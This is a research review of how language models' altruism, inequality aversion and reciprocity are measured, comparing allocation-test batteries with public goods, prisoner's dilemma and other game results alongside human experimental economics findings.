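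Steering away from altruism has been less reliable than steering towards it. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, moderate negative steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering increased its gifts. They suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Part of the reason could be that their model gave only $15 by default, so it had little room to give less, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model started near half. The text a steered model writes can also be misleading. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, strong steering tripled the altruism rating another model assigned to the answers but raised the payment by only 50%.

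Ma's attempt to steer giving seems to have failed, though Ma interprets it more favourably. Ma tried to strengthen or weaken the effect of a female persona on the dictator's gift, using 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength. The persona had a statistically significant effect in 320 of them, and in 315 of those it increased giving, even when the steering was meant to reduce it. Ma attributes the lack of a pattern to complex interactions inside the model.

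Chance is a simpler explanation. Before any steering, the female persona already had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. If that estimate was correct, repeating the unsteered experiment would give a significant positive result about a fifth of the time and a significant negative one almost never, which is close to what Ma found. The steering was probably too weak to matter, because the part of the persona vector that pointed towards giving was still small after being multiplied by 30.

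## Fifteen preference tests against three social dilemmas

Steering a small model changed its generosity in several games at once, but that doesn't show whether an ordinary model's score on an allocation task predicts how it will play a strategic game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three models a battery of simple choices and had them play three games, then estimated the models' preferences separately from the choices and from the games, in the same units.

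### The battery

The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each made 220 decisions across fifteen tests. Ten of the tests come from earlier research on people, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five.

| Test | Decisions | What the model chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| Binary dictator choices | 39 | Two allocations |
| Equality Equivalence Test | 10 | An equal allocation and an unequal one |
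| Model-based SVO menus | 52 | Two allocations |
| SVO slider | 6 | Nine allocations |
| Budget allocation | 50 | Ten points on a budget line |
| Social budget lines | 8 | Eleven points on a budget line |
| Nine environmental tests | 55 | Mostly tokens for itself or for an environmental cause |

The first six are allocation tasks with a passive recipient. In budget-line tasks, the model decides how much to give up when each token it loses is worth more or less than one token to the recipient. In the Equality Equivalence Test, the unequal option puts the chooser ahead in one list and behind in the other. The chooser's payoff changes from row to row, so the row where it switches options shows how much it would give up to help or hurt the recipient.

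The environmental tests are there because the games also have environmental consequences. In some games, the model can spend tokens to retire EU emission permits so that nobody can use them.

Combining fifteen tests is better than relying on the slider alone, because a quirk of one format should affect the estimate less when fourteen others also contribute.

### Three games with the partner's rule in the prompt

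In each game, the model plays one to five rounds with a partner. Each player gets ten new tokens every round and chooses a whole number from 0 to 10.

In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens the model contributes. For each token contributed, the model gets one amount back and its partner receives another. Both amounts vary from game to game, between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens. If they are 0.6 and 0.8, the model loses 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes, and the partner gains 0.8.

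In the collective-risk dilemma, players contribute tokens to prevent a loss. If their total contribution falls short of a threshold, they may lose some or all of what they kept. Suppose the threshold is 10, the partner gives 5, and missing the threshold carries a 90% chance of losing everything. A selfish model that keeps all 10 of its tokens ends up with 1 on average, while one that gives 5 ends up with 5. A selfish model should therefore give 5, which also protects the partner's remaining tokens.

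In the common-pool resource dilemma, each player chooses how much effort to put into exploiting a shared stock. More effort by either player lowers the return on everyone's effort. In one version, a selfish model whose partner puts in 5 units earns the most by putting in 6 or 7 units, not 10.

A selfish player can therefore leave its partner fairly well off in the last two games. The public goods game is a cleaner test of altruism because a contribution in the last round always reduces the contributor's own payoff.

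Each game also has an environmental score, which the prompt lists separately and which never adds to anyone's earnings. In some public goods games, contributing harms the environment, so a model can't help both the environment and its partner.

The partner is a script that follows a simple rule. It might contribute the same amount every round, copy the model's previous move, or stop contributing for a round if the model gave less than 5. The prompt states which rule applies, so the model doesn't have to guess how its partner will behave, but it still has to plan around the rule.

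Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios for each game and had each model play 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once. Across 25 sets of instructions, including one with no mention of preferences, this comes to about 315,000 games.

### Selfish or short-sighted?

Suppose a model contributes nothing in the first of two rounds of the public goods game, with returns of 0.6 and 0.8 as before. Whether this shows selfishness depends on the partner. One possible partner contributes 10 in both rounds, whatever the model does. Another contributes 10 in the first round, then 10 in the second if the model gave at least 5 and nothing if it gave less.

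The table shows what different agents should contribute in the first round. In it, w is the weight on the partner's payoff in the weighted-sum formula.

| Agent | Partner always gives 10 | Partner stops if the model gives less than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, looks ahead | 0 | 5 |
| Selfish, considers only this round | 0 | 0 |
| w = 0.4, looks ahead | 0 | 5 |
| w = 0.4, considers only this round | 0 | 0 |
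| Concern for the total, with or without looking ahead | 10 | 10 |

Contributing nothing with the partner that always gives is evidence that w is below 0.5, but it isn't evidence about planning. Selfishness alone can't explain contributing nothing when the partner may stop giving, because giving 5 tokens loses the agent 2 and brings in 8 in the next round. A selfish agent that looked ahead would therefore give 5. A model that gives nothing to this partner has probably failed to look ahead, and it might still care somewhat about its partner.

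A researcher who assumed perfect planning would find that no positive weight on the partner's payoff explains the zero, and might invent another motive. One who ignored planning would mistake a selfish investment of 5 tokens for partial generosity.

Economists have had a similar problem with people. In a one-shot public goods game, a selfish player should contribute nothing, and contributions can't be negative, so any mistake the player makes looks like generosity. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) proposed a model with separate parameters for altruism and error.

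Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, then estimated both from an experiment. They gave 32 students 25 tokens in each of ten one-shot games and varied what a contribution cost the student separately from what it gave others. In groups of two, when contributing a token cost 1 cent, students contributed an average of 6.7 tokens if each gave the other person 2 cents and 14.5 if each gave 12 cents. When each token gave the other person 6 cents, average contributions fell from 11.7 tokens to 7.7 as the cost rose from 1 cent to 3.

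Error could explain the effect of the cost, because people should make mistakes more often when they cost less. But it can't explain the effect of the benefit, since a mistake costs the contributor the same however much the other person gains. So the students must have cared at least a little about the other person's payoff.

### How the estimate works

Abels and colleagues extend this approach to longer games and more motives. They assume that a model scores each outcome with this formula:

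U = m·[(1 − a)·x + a·y] − q·|x − y| + v·E

x is the model's total payoff, y is the partner's, and E is the environmental score. The parameters m, q and v are the weights the model gives to money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means that the model favors inequality. The altruism parameter a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. At a = 0 the model gives weight only to its own money, at a = 1 only to the partner's, and at a = 0.5 it weights both equally and so favors a higher total.

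The formula gives a value to each of the eleven possible moves. Five more parameters describe how the model gets from these values to a choice:

- **Noise.** Better moves are more likely but not certain, as in Cook and colleagues' analysis of dictator offers.
- **Short planning.** The model sometimes considers only the current round.
- **Discounting.** When it does look ahead, it may give later rounds less weight.
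- **Repetition.** It may tend to repeat or avoid its previous move.
- **Lapses.** It occasionally picks a number at random.

The researchers then look for combinations of preferences and parameters that make the observed choices likely. Some combinations fit almost equally well, and the method favours those that need fewer mistakes. So if selfishness and poor planning explain a choice equally well, the estimate leans towards selfishness. For the battery, which has no later rounds, they use the same formula with only noise and lapses.

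The extra parameters appear useful. When Abels and colleagues tested the full model on scenarios left out of the fitting, it generally predicted choices better than a version that assumed nearly perfect planning. They acknowledge, however, that this doesn't establish a unique way to separate an AI agent's preferences from the quality of its decisions.

### Generous in the battery, selfish in the games

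Without a persona prompt, measured altruism was near 0.5 for all three models in the battery and near zero in each of the games. Concern for the environment was also high in the battery and generally much lower in the games.

The size of the difference is easiest to see in the public goods game. When both players earn at the same rate and the environment isn't at stake, the partner always gains more from a token contributed in the last round than the model loses. An agent with a = 0.5 should therefore contribute all ten tokens in every such game. An agent with a = 0.05 should contribute only if it loses less than about a twentieth of what the partner gains from each token, which almost never happens.

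The estimated weight on inequality was close to zero in both the battery and the games. Cook and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that nearly all the models they tested were more averse to inequality than people are. They used different models, but the tasks may matter too. The total was fixed in their dictator game but varies in this battery, and the models here seem to have put more weight on the size of the total than on dividing it equally.

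The estimate of 0.5 may not reflect a real preference. Before seeing any data, the method treats every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its estimate starts at 0.5 and could have stayed near there if the models answered at random. The battery can detect other values, since it gave estimates close to 0 and 1 when prompts told the models to be selfish or altruistic. But the models could still have answered at random when they had no such instructions.

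Abels and colleagues also tested whether the gap mattered for behaviour by using the preferences from the battery to predict what the models would do in the final round of each game. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept their own payoffs high and their partners' low. Gemma's behaviour there was similar but less extreme.

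The predictions depend on all the estimated preferences together, so the test shows that the battery as a whole predicts play badly, but not how much of the error comes from the altruism estimate. For example, the battery suggested strong environmental concern, so part of the error in the public goods game could come from overestimating how much the models would pay to help the environment.

### Why short planning can't explain the last round

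In the final round, the model's choice can't affect what the partner does, because the partner's rule never responds to the model's current move and no rounds follow. In the public goods game, the model can also choose without predicting the partner's contribution, because its own contribution costs the same and gives the same whatever the partner contributes.

The last round of that game is therefore an allocation task, although it isn't described as one. Strategic games usually also measure beliefs and foresight, but those can't explain why a model would give in a dictator game and keep everything here. Dreber and colleagues found a link between dictator giving and cooperation in people only where self-interest gave no reason to cooperate. The last round meets that condition, and the battery still predicted more generosity than occurred.

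One remaining explanation is the payoff arithmetic. The battery lists what each person gets, while in the games the model has to work it out from a set of rules. For example, when a contributed token returns 0.6 to the model and 0.8 to its partner, contributing normally raises the total by 0.4. But some games convert earnings so that the model receives twice as much as its partner for the same result. Contributing a token then lowers the model's earnings by 0.53 and raises the partner's by 0.53, so the total doesn't change. Maximizing the total requires calculating both effects, whereas maximizing the model's own earnings only requires seeing that contributing lowers them.

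Arithmetic errors would favour the model's own payoff only if they were lopsided, for example if models noticed what they lost by contributing but overlooked what their partner gained. When told to care only about other people's payoffs, the models mostly acted that way in the games, so they evidently knew which moves helped the partner. They may still have been bad at comparing the partner's gain with their own loss.

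How each game was described could also matter. The prompts presented contributions as going to a community, which sounds more like an invitation to give than a contest. But they also stated the number of rounds and, after each one, reported both players' moves and the running totals. A model might take this as a problem of maximising its score, or recognise the public goods game and give the textbook answer. Each game had only one description, so the experiment can't test whether the wording affected the results.

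Models do not always play selfishly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a repeated public goods game than at the start, and only one contributed less. This may be partly because they played in groups of language models rather than with scripted players.

A motive that the formula leaves out, such as reciprocity, might also explain the gap. A model might give to a passive recipient but refuse to give to a partner that has contributed nothing, and that refusal would be scored as selfishness under the formula. Researchers can check this with existing data, because many of the scripted partners contributed generously. If reciprocity explains the gap, models should have given those partners much more in the last round.

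The partner's situation also differs. A passive recipient in the preference tests gets only what the chooser allocates, while the partner in a game has its own ten tokens each round. A model that follows a norm of sharing with people who have nothing would give in the tests but not in the game. That preference is sensible, but the formula can't represent it.

Abels and colleagues specify low reasoning effort for the battery but don't specify a setting for the games. If the models reasoned more in the games, that could also account for some of the gap, given the effect of reasoning in Li and Shirado's experiments.

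Two changes would make these explanations much easier to separate. Researchers could compare only one-round games, in which the model has no past moves to repeat or reward. They could also list both players' payoffs for all eleven contributions and show the model the same list once as a game and once as a plain allocation task. If the model gives in both versions, its selfish play probably came from trouble working out the payoffs. If it gives only in the plain version, the description of the task as a game is a more likely cause. Using the same reasoning effort throughout would be easy and would remove another explanation.

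### When the models are told what to value

The same experiment included 24 persona prompts. One told the model to care only about its own material outcome, another only about other people's, and others combined these with concern for the environment or a preference for equal or unequal payoffs. None of the prompts included a formula or numbers.

The estimates matched the extreme instructions well. The altruism figures below are averages over the personas with each target.

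| Instructed altruism | Estimate from the battery | Estimate from the games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.958 | 0.929 |

The models can act generously in these games, and the method can detect it when they do. So the near-zero estimates in the condition without personas probably reflect what the models do by default in a game, not an inability to be altruistic in one.

Finer distinctions were less reliable. Personas with a target money weight m of one third averaged 0.471 in the games, and those with a target of one half averaged 0.484. A researcher could not tell the two groups apart by these averages, although the second was supposed to give money 50% more weight.

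Some instructions also had different effects in different games. The persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game, but 0.423 in the common-pool resource dilemma. The design of that game may partly explain the lower weight. If the stock is full and regrows by 10 units a round, the players can take up to 10 units without leaving less for the next round. A model that cares only about the environment then has no reason to take less than that, so its choices are weak evidence of how much it cares.

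### Does play in one game predict play in another?

Abels and colleagues also used the preferences and decision parameters they had estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal agent that had the preferences described in the persona prompt and acted on them almost perfectly.

In most comparisons, predictions based on a model's play in another game matched its actual move at least as often as the ideal agent did. They did slightly worse for Qwen's choices in the common-pool resource dilemma, and for Muse's contributions to the public good when based on its common-pool play. The collective-risk dilemma was the most useful game to predict from, perhaps because it resembles both of the others, in that players give something up to contribute and face a threat of shared loss.

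This suggests that the estimates capture something that carries over from game to game. But they were compared with an ideal agent that almost never makes a mistake, and any measure that penalises confident errors will favour a model that allows for noise. The results also average over 23 personas with very different goals. An AI model given the same instruction to be altruistic before two games will probably be altruistic in both, which is little evidence that its own preferences are stable. The stronger evidence is that altruism was similar and near zero in all three games when there was no persona.

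The battery predicted altruism much better with personas than without them. For Gemma and Qwen, its altruism estimates correlated strongly with those from the games, as did the intended values and the estimates from other games. The battery therefore predicted which personas would be more generous in a game, even though it badly overestimated the models' generosity without personas. Using another game instead of the battery had the clearest advantage for the weights on money and the environment.

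### What the same comparison shows in people

Studies of people usually test whether those who give more in the dictator game also cooperate more. In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found that they do, and called this general tendency to give up something to help others a "cooperative phenotype". Several later studies found similar correlations between games, though not every study has found a strong link with dictator giving.

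Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether people's behavior in one game was related to their behavior in others and to their everyday helpfulness in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. They recruited 363 people to play dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On another day, participants leaving the laboratory met someone who asked for help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or was collecting money.

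Two thirds of the correlations between decisions in the games were statistically significant. Only one of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was significant, fewer than chance alone would typically produce. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), reaches the same conclusion. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that one of 40 correlations was significant, and none were after correcting for multiple tests.

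Some of these tests had little power to detect a correlation. Only 50 people were asked to carry boxes, and 88% of them helped, so there was little variation to predict. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The combined data on donations are more informative. About 180 people were asked for money, so a correlation of about 0.15 would have been significant, but dictator giving still didn't predict how much they gave.

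These results are compatible with a cooperative phenotype that appears mainly in economic games. People may have one idea of how to behave in laboratory games, where they know researchers are studying them, and another for when a stranger asks them to give to charity. Similarly, a language model's consistency across familiar games may not extend to the tasks it does for users.

Even in the laboratory, a preference measure can predict a group's behaviour but fail to predict individuals' behaviour. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) used a modified dictator game to estimate β, Fehr and Schmidt's measure of how much a person dislikes having more than others. People chose between taking £20 and leaving the other person nothing, or an equal payment to both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone who chooses £10 each over £20 alone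 has a β of at least 0.5.

The same people then played a public goods game in which contributing £1 cost a player 30p and gave the other player 70p. For a player who is ahead, contributing £1 narrows the gap by £1, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 0.3. Anyone with a lower β should contribute nothing, whatever they expect the other player to do.

| | Contributed nothing | Contributed something |
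|---|---|---|
| β below 0.3 (20 people) | 7 | 13 |
| β above 0.3 (41 people) | 10 | 31 |

The theory roughly predicted how many people would contribute nothing, but not which people. It predicts at least 20, and 17 contributed nothing, but only 7 of those 17 were people predicted to do so. The people predicted to contribute nothing did not differ significantly from the rest. Blanco and colleagues could discover this only because they measured β and contributions in the same sample.

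The language models show nearly the opposite pattern. The battery got their average behaviour wrong but ranked the personas well by altruism. Ranking personas was much easier than ranking people, because some personas cared only about themselves and others only about everyone else, and two people in an experiment rarely differ that much.

It is unknown whether a model that gives more than other models also cooperates more when nobody tells it what to value. All three models had altruism near 0.5 in the battery and near zero in the games, so there was almost no variation between models to correlate. If the true correlation were 0.3, about as strong as the link between SVO and cooperation in people, researchers would need roughly 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

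## What a one-sided gift cannot show: reciprocity and conditional cooperation

Suppose two agents both split the money evenly as dictators. In a prisoner's dilemma, one always cooperates. The other plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. Each agent plays ten rounds. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

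| Agent | Partner always cooperates (agent/partner) | Partner always defects (agent/partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30/30 | 0/50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30/30 | 9/14 |

If the first agent cares only about the total number of points, it should keep cooperating with a defector, because their games produce 50 points in total and tit-for-tat's games with the defector produce only 23. But it also gives its partner a reason to defect, since the partner gets 50 points by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the partner still gets 30 by always cooperating but only 14 by always defecting.

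A researcher who had only the dictator scores couldn't tell these agents apart, because a recipient who can't act gives the dictator nothing to respond to. The agents differ in conditional cooperation, which means cooperating when others do, or are expected to, and not otherwise. This might partly explain why altruism scores from passive tasks predicted so little of how the models in the previous section played.

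### Asking for a rule

Economists can measure conditional cooperation in people without making them guess what others will do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a public good. Each contributed token paid every group member 0.4, so contributing a token cost the contributor 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2.

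The students first chose an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a 21-row table with what they would contribute for each average amount the others might contribute. In each group, a die roll picked one member whose table would count, and the computer looked up that person's contribution in it after the other three had made theirs. Everyone played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish person should write 0 in every row.

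Thirteen of the 44 students did so. Half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others contributed more. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest contributed somewhat less than the others. Another six students matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then contributed less as the others contributed more.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this mixture explains why contributions usually fall when people play a public goods game repeatedly. Suppose three players each contribute 80% of the other members' average contribution in the previous round, and a fourth, a free rider, never contributes. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they contribute 5.3 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 1.5 in the fourth. If a player like the other three replaced the free rider, all four would still contribute 5.1 tokens each in the fourth round. An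 observer who saw only the fourth round of the game with the free rider would badly underestimate the three players' willingness to contribute.

Still, a completed table doesn't prove that someone is responding to how others behaved. An inequality-averse agent with β above 0.6 would also match the others exactly, though it cares only about final payoffs and not about whether anyone was kind. While it contributes less than the others, it earns more than they do, and each token it adds costs it 0.6 but narrows its lead over every other member by one token. Once it has matched them, contributing more would put it behind.

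### The same choice after a kind or unkind act

To tell whether people are responding to a partner's conduct or to the payoffs themselves, researchers have to keep the payoffs the same and change only what happened before. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) did this with 174 Swiss students in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*. Each student made 39 choices between two ways of allocating money between themselves and a passive partner. They then made 78 more choices in which the partner had first given up a third allocation. Giving it up was kind to the student in 39 of these choices and unkind in the other 39.

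In one of the kind versions, the partner could have taken 530 points and left the student with 550. The partner gave that up and let the student choose either 1,050 points for the student and 270 for the partner, or 690 for the student and 390 for the partner. A student who chooses the second option gives up 360 points so that the partner gets 120 more. A student who does this after the kind act, but not when the partner is passive, is rewarding the partner.

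The weighted-sum formula needs only one more term to represent this:

U = x + (b + r)·y

Here b is the baseline weight on the other person's payoff and r depends on how that person has behaved. It is positive after a kind act, negative after an unkind one and zero if the other person has done nothing. An ordinary dictator game can only measure b. (Bruhin and colleagues write the formula so that the weights on the two payoffs add up to 1, and let the baseline differ depending on whether the chooser is ahead or behind.)

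For the average student, r was fairly small. A student who was ahead would pay about 33 cents to give a passive partner a dollar, and at most 50 cents if the partner had been kind. So b was about 0.33 and r was no more than 0.17.

The averages combine three types of people. About 40% were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the partner a dollar when they were ahead and 19 cents when they were behind. They also reciprocated moderately. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind, and who didn't reward kindness at all. The remaining 10% would pay to reduce the partner's payoff when they were behind, and otherwise acted selfishly. For all three types, preferences about the distribution of money mattered more than reciprocity.

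This makes the dictator game look more useful than the opening example suggests. If people's baseline weights matter more than their reactions to conduct, a task that measures only the baseline captures most of their preferences. The types also predicted behaviour fairly well in other games, where the students decided whether to return money to someone who had trusted them, and whether to reward or punish someone for an earlier choice. However, the students who disliked being behind returned money when it didn't cost too much, although their type predicted that they never would.

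The baseline weights can explain much of why half of the people in one experiment matched others' contributions while reciprocity was weak in the other experiment. Suppose a strong altruist plays the public goods game of Fischbacher and colleagues, and the other three members all contribute the same amount. While the altruist is contributing less than they are, each token costs it 0.6 and gives the others 1.2, which is worth 0.86 × 1.2, or about 1.03, to the altruist. Once giving another token would put the altruist behind, the others' gain is worth only about 0.23 to it. The altruist therefore matches the others even with r at zero, while a moderate altruist contributes nothing. This is an approximation, since the weights come from choices about one other person, but it gives roughly the right proportions of matchers and free riders.

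Allocation tasks may reveal some conditional cooperation, provided they include cases where the chooser has less than the recipient as well as cases where the chooser has more. The standard dictator game mostly covers cases where the chooser has more, since few dictators would give away more than half.

### Twenty-five models and their partners

Affonso (April 2026) reports the largest set of results on how language models respond to a partner, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games count as cooperation games, including three public goods games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one of which has the payoffs in the opening example. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The options were labelled with random letters and listed in random order, which rules out some of the problems with earlier experiments.

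Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
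| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Affonso uses these rates in the supplementary data to classify ten models as strict reciprocators, including all six from Anthropic. Three Gemini 3 models are grudge-holders, which cooperate with cooperative partners but almost never cooperate after a defection. Eight models respond to their partners more weakly, and three defect nearly all the time whatever the partner does. The remaining model, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

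For the reciprocators, the overall rate depends heavily on the partners they met. Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time because it nearly always cooperated with cooperators, nearly never with defectors, and met more of the former. Its partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, while those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had cooperated in only 50%. After the first round, Haiku cooperated about 37% of the time and Opus about 68%. With the same response rates and Opus's mix of partners, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time, so nearly half of the gap would disappear. (Some of the difference in partners was the models' own doing, because partners that play tit-for-tat repay every defection. But the nine frontier models also met only scripted partners, while the others played against each other as well.)

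The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is less meaningful than it sounds. Affonso calls cooperation right after a partner's defection "forgiveness" and sets the cut-off for grudge-holders at a forgiveness rate of 3%. Tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection, so it would count as a grudge-holder, although it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does. GPT-4.1 also falls below the cut-off but is listed as a strict reciprocator. A better test would pair each agent with a partner that defects only in round 3. Tit-for-tat would defect in round 4 and cooperate again from round 5, while an agent that held a grudge would defect until the end.

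Pooling the results from different games can also make a model look more responsive than it is. If a model always cooperates in one game and always defects in another, and plays both against a copy of itself, its moves will match its partner's perfectly even though it isn't responding to them. The strongest reciprocators probably were responding to their partners. According to Affonso, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated, and far less with one that always defected.

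### What changes in the last round

A purely selfish player should defect in the last round. Affonso distinguishes models that keep cooperating, such as Opus 4.6, from models that cooperate until the last round and then defect, such as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round 9 to zero in the last round. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

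Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as valuable in itself, in a way that overrides strategic calculation, but its cooperation seems more conditional than that. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. At those rates, it would reach its last-round cooperation rate of 56.9% if about 59% of its partners had just cooperated, which is plausible. So Opus probably didn't cooperate with everyone at the end, but it seems to have kept rewarding cooperative partners when it had nothing left to gain.

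De Melo and colleagues found the same pattern more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the last of 20 rounds, it always cooperated with generous partners, while models generally defected against partners who had tried to exploit them. GPT-5.2 always defected in that round, even against generous partners. Gemini 3 always cooperated in that round with a generous partner who had a good reputation, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Pro's zero in Affonso's games. Last-round defection may therefore depend on the prompt and the partner as well as the model.

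GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 are both strict reciprocators in Affonso's classification, but they behave very differently in the last round. Before that round, a model could cooperate with a cooperative partner out of concern for the partner, because of a norm of returning favours, or because it expects the partner to cooperate in return. The third reason no longer applies in the last round.

### Could a dictator score have revealed any of this?

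For the same reason, a dictator score should be most useful for predicting the last round. A model that gives nothing as dictator probably has little reason to cooperate at the end. One that gives a lot should at least be more likely to cooperate then if its partner is cooperative. The score can't measure how differently a model treats cooperators and defectors, whether it forgives, or how willing it is to invest in cooperation early on.

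Affonso's 38 games include a dictator game, but the paper doesn't report what each model gave. The data are public, so it would be fairly easy to check whether giving predicts last-round cooperation or the response rates. With 25 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant.

For now, three of the models also appear in Li and Shirado's earlier experiment with single games, which allows a rough comparison.

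| Model | Share given as dictator (Li and Shirado) | Cooperation after partner cooperated (Affonso) | Cooperation after partner defected (Affonso) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

Two models that gave almost the same share responded very differently to cooperation, and the least generous of the three was the most willing to cooperate after a defection. Three models with different prompts can't establish a general rule, but they show that models that split almost evenly can behave very differently towards a partner.

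DeepSeek-V3, which split evenly but defected in nearly every single-round game, cooperates more than half the time after its partner has cooperated. This fits the suggestion that it defected because it expected its partner to defect. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 single-round games when the cooperative option always came first, but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games, where the order was random. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, its rate was between 43% and 57%. A label such as "unconditional defector" evidently describes how a model behaves under a particular set of prompts.

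### Personas that cooperate with everyone, or only with some

In an earlier study, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (first posted in 2023), Phelps and Russell (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both kinds of game under fifteen personas. The personas fell into five groups and ranged from "a selfless philanthropist" to "a cunning strategist". Each played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against four scripted partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection.

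| Persona group | Dictator game (0 to 1) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 67% |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 62% |
| Control | 0.18 | 56% |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 41% |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 34% |

The groups ranked in the same order in both games. This agrees with the later finding that a battery of preference tests can predict which personas will be more generous in a game. But the selfish personas' dictator scores would not have predicted 41% cooperation. These personas may have been trying to keep a profitable partner, or some of their cooperation may have been careless mistakes.

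Phelps and Russell expected altruistic personas to cooperate with everyone and cooperative personas to play something like tit-for-tat. The cooperative personas did cooperate more with a tit-for-tat partner that started by cooperating than with one that started by defecting. The altruistic personas cooperated less with uncooperative partners in the two older versions of GPT-3.5, but in the newest version, from November 2023, they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner.

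The same description of an altruist therefore produced conditional cooperation in some versions and nearly unconditional cooperation in another. Someone choosing a version to use as a negotiator would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from a game in which the other side never moves.

### One response to a known move

Repeated games show how a model treats its partner, but they also require planning and prediction, which allocation tasks were meant to avoid. A good compromise is to tell the model what the other player has already done and let it respond once. This is the position of the second mover in a prisoner's dilemma, the responder in an ultimatum game, the trustee who decides how much of an investment to return, and an observer who can pay to punish someone.

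Each of these choices is an allocation task that follows a move by the partner. With the payoffs from the opening example, the second mover chooses between 3/3 and 5/0 if the partner has cooperated, and between 0/5 and 1/1 if the partner has defected. Different preferences lead to different pairs of answers.

| Second mover | Even-rate dictator split | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
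| Selfish | Keeps everything | Defects | Defects |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Keeps everything | Defects | Cooperates |
| Concern for the total | Indifferent | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Inequality aversion, α = 1, β = 0.6 | Splits evenly | Cooperates | Defects |
| Reciprocal, b = 0.5, r = ±0.3 | Keeps everything | Cooperates | Defects |

The third and fourth rows could be the two agents in the opening example, since an agent that cares only about the total might well split evenly. In the second row, moderate concern for others can lead an agent to cooperate only with defectors because of the payoffs. Cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gives the other player 4, while cooperating with a cooperator loses it 2 and gives 3. Affonso writes that Llama 3.3 70B's backward responses match no known heuristic. A fixed, moderate weight on the partner's payoff is a possible explanation,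 but probably not the right one, because Llama mostly defected in both cases and the rates combine games with different payoffs.

The agents in the last two rows give the same answers for different reasons. To tell them apart, a researcher can offer the same two choices again and say that a random draw, not the other player, determined which pair of allocations was available. The inequality-averse agent answers as before. The reciprocal agent now has only its baseline weight of 0.5, so it takes 5/0 from the first pair and 0/5 from the second. Bruhin and colleagues' experiment uses the same logic, and it would be simple to run on a model.

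The model needs some extra competence, though it does not have to forecast anything. It has to connect the earlier move to the remaining payoffs, and it can judge whether that move was kind only by comparing it with the other player's alternatives. A trustee also has to remember that the investment grew before reaching it.

A language model could also appear reciprocal by copying the last move in its prompt. De Melo and colleagues suspected their older models of doing this. Their harmony game would be a good check here too, since a second mover that answers defection with defection in that game is either copying or giving up much of its own payoff to punish.

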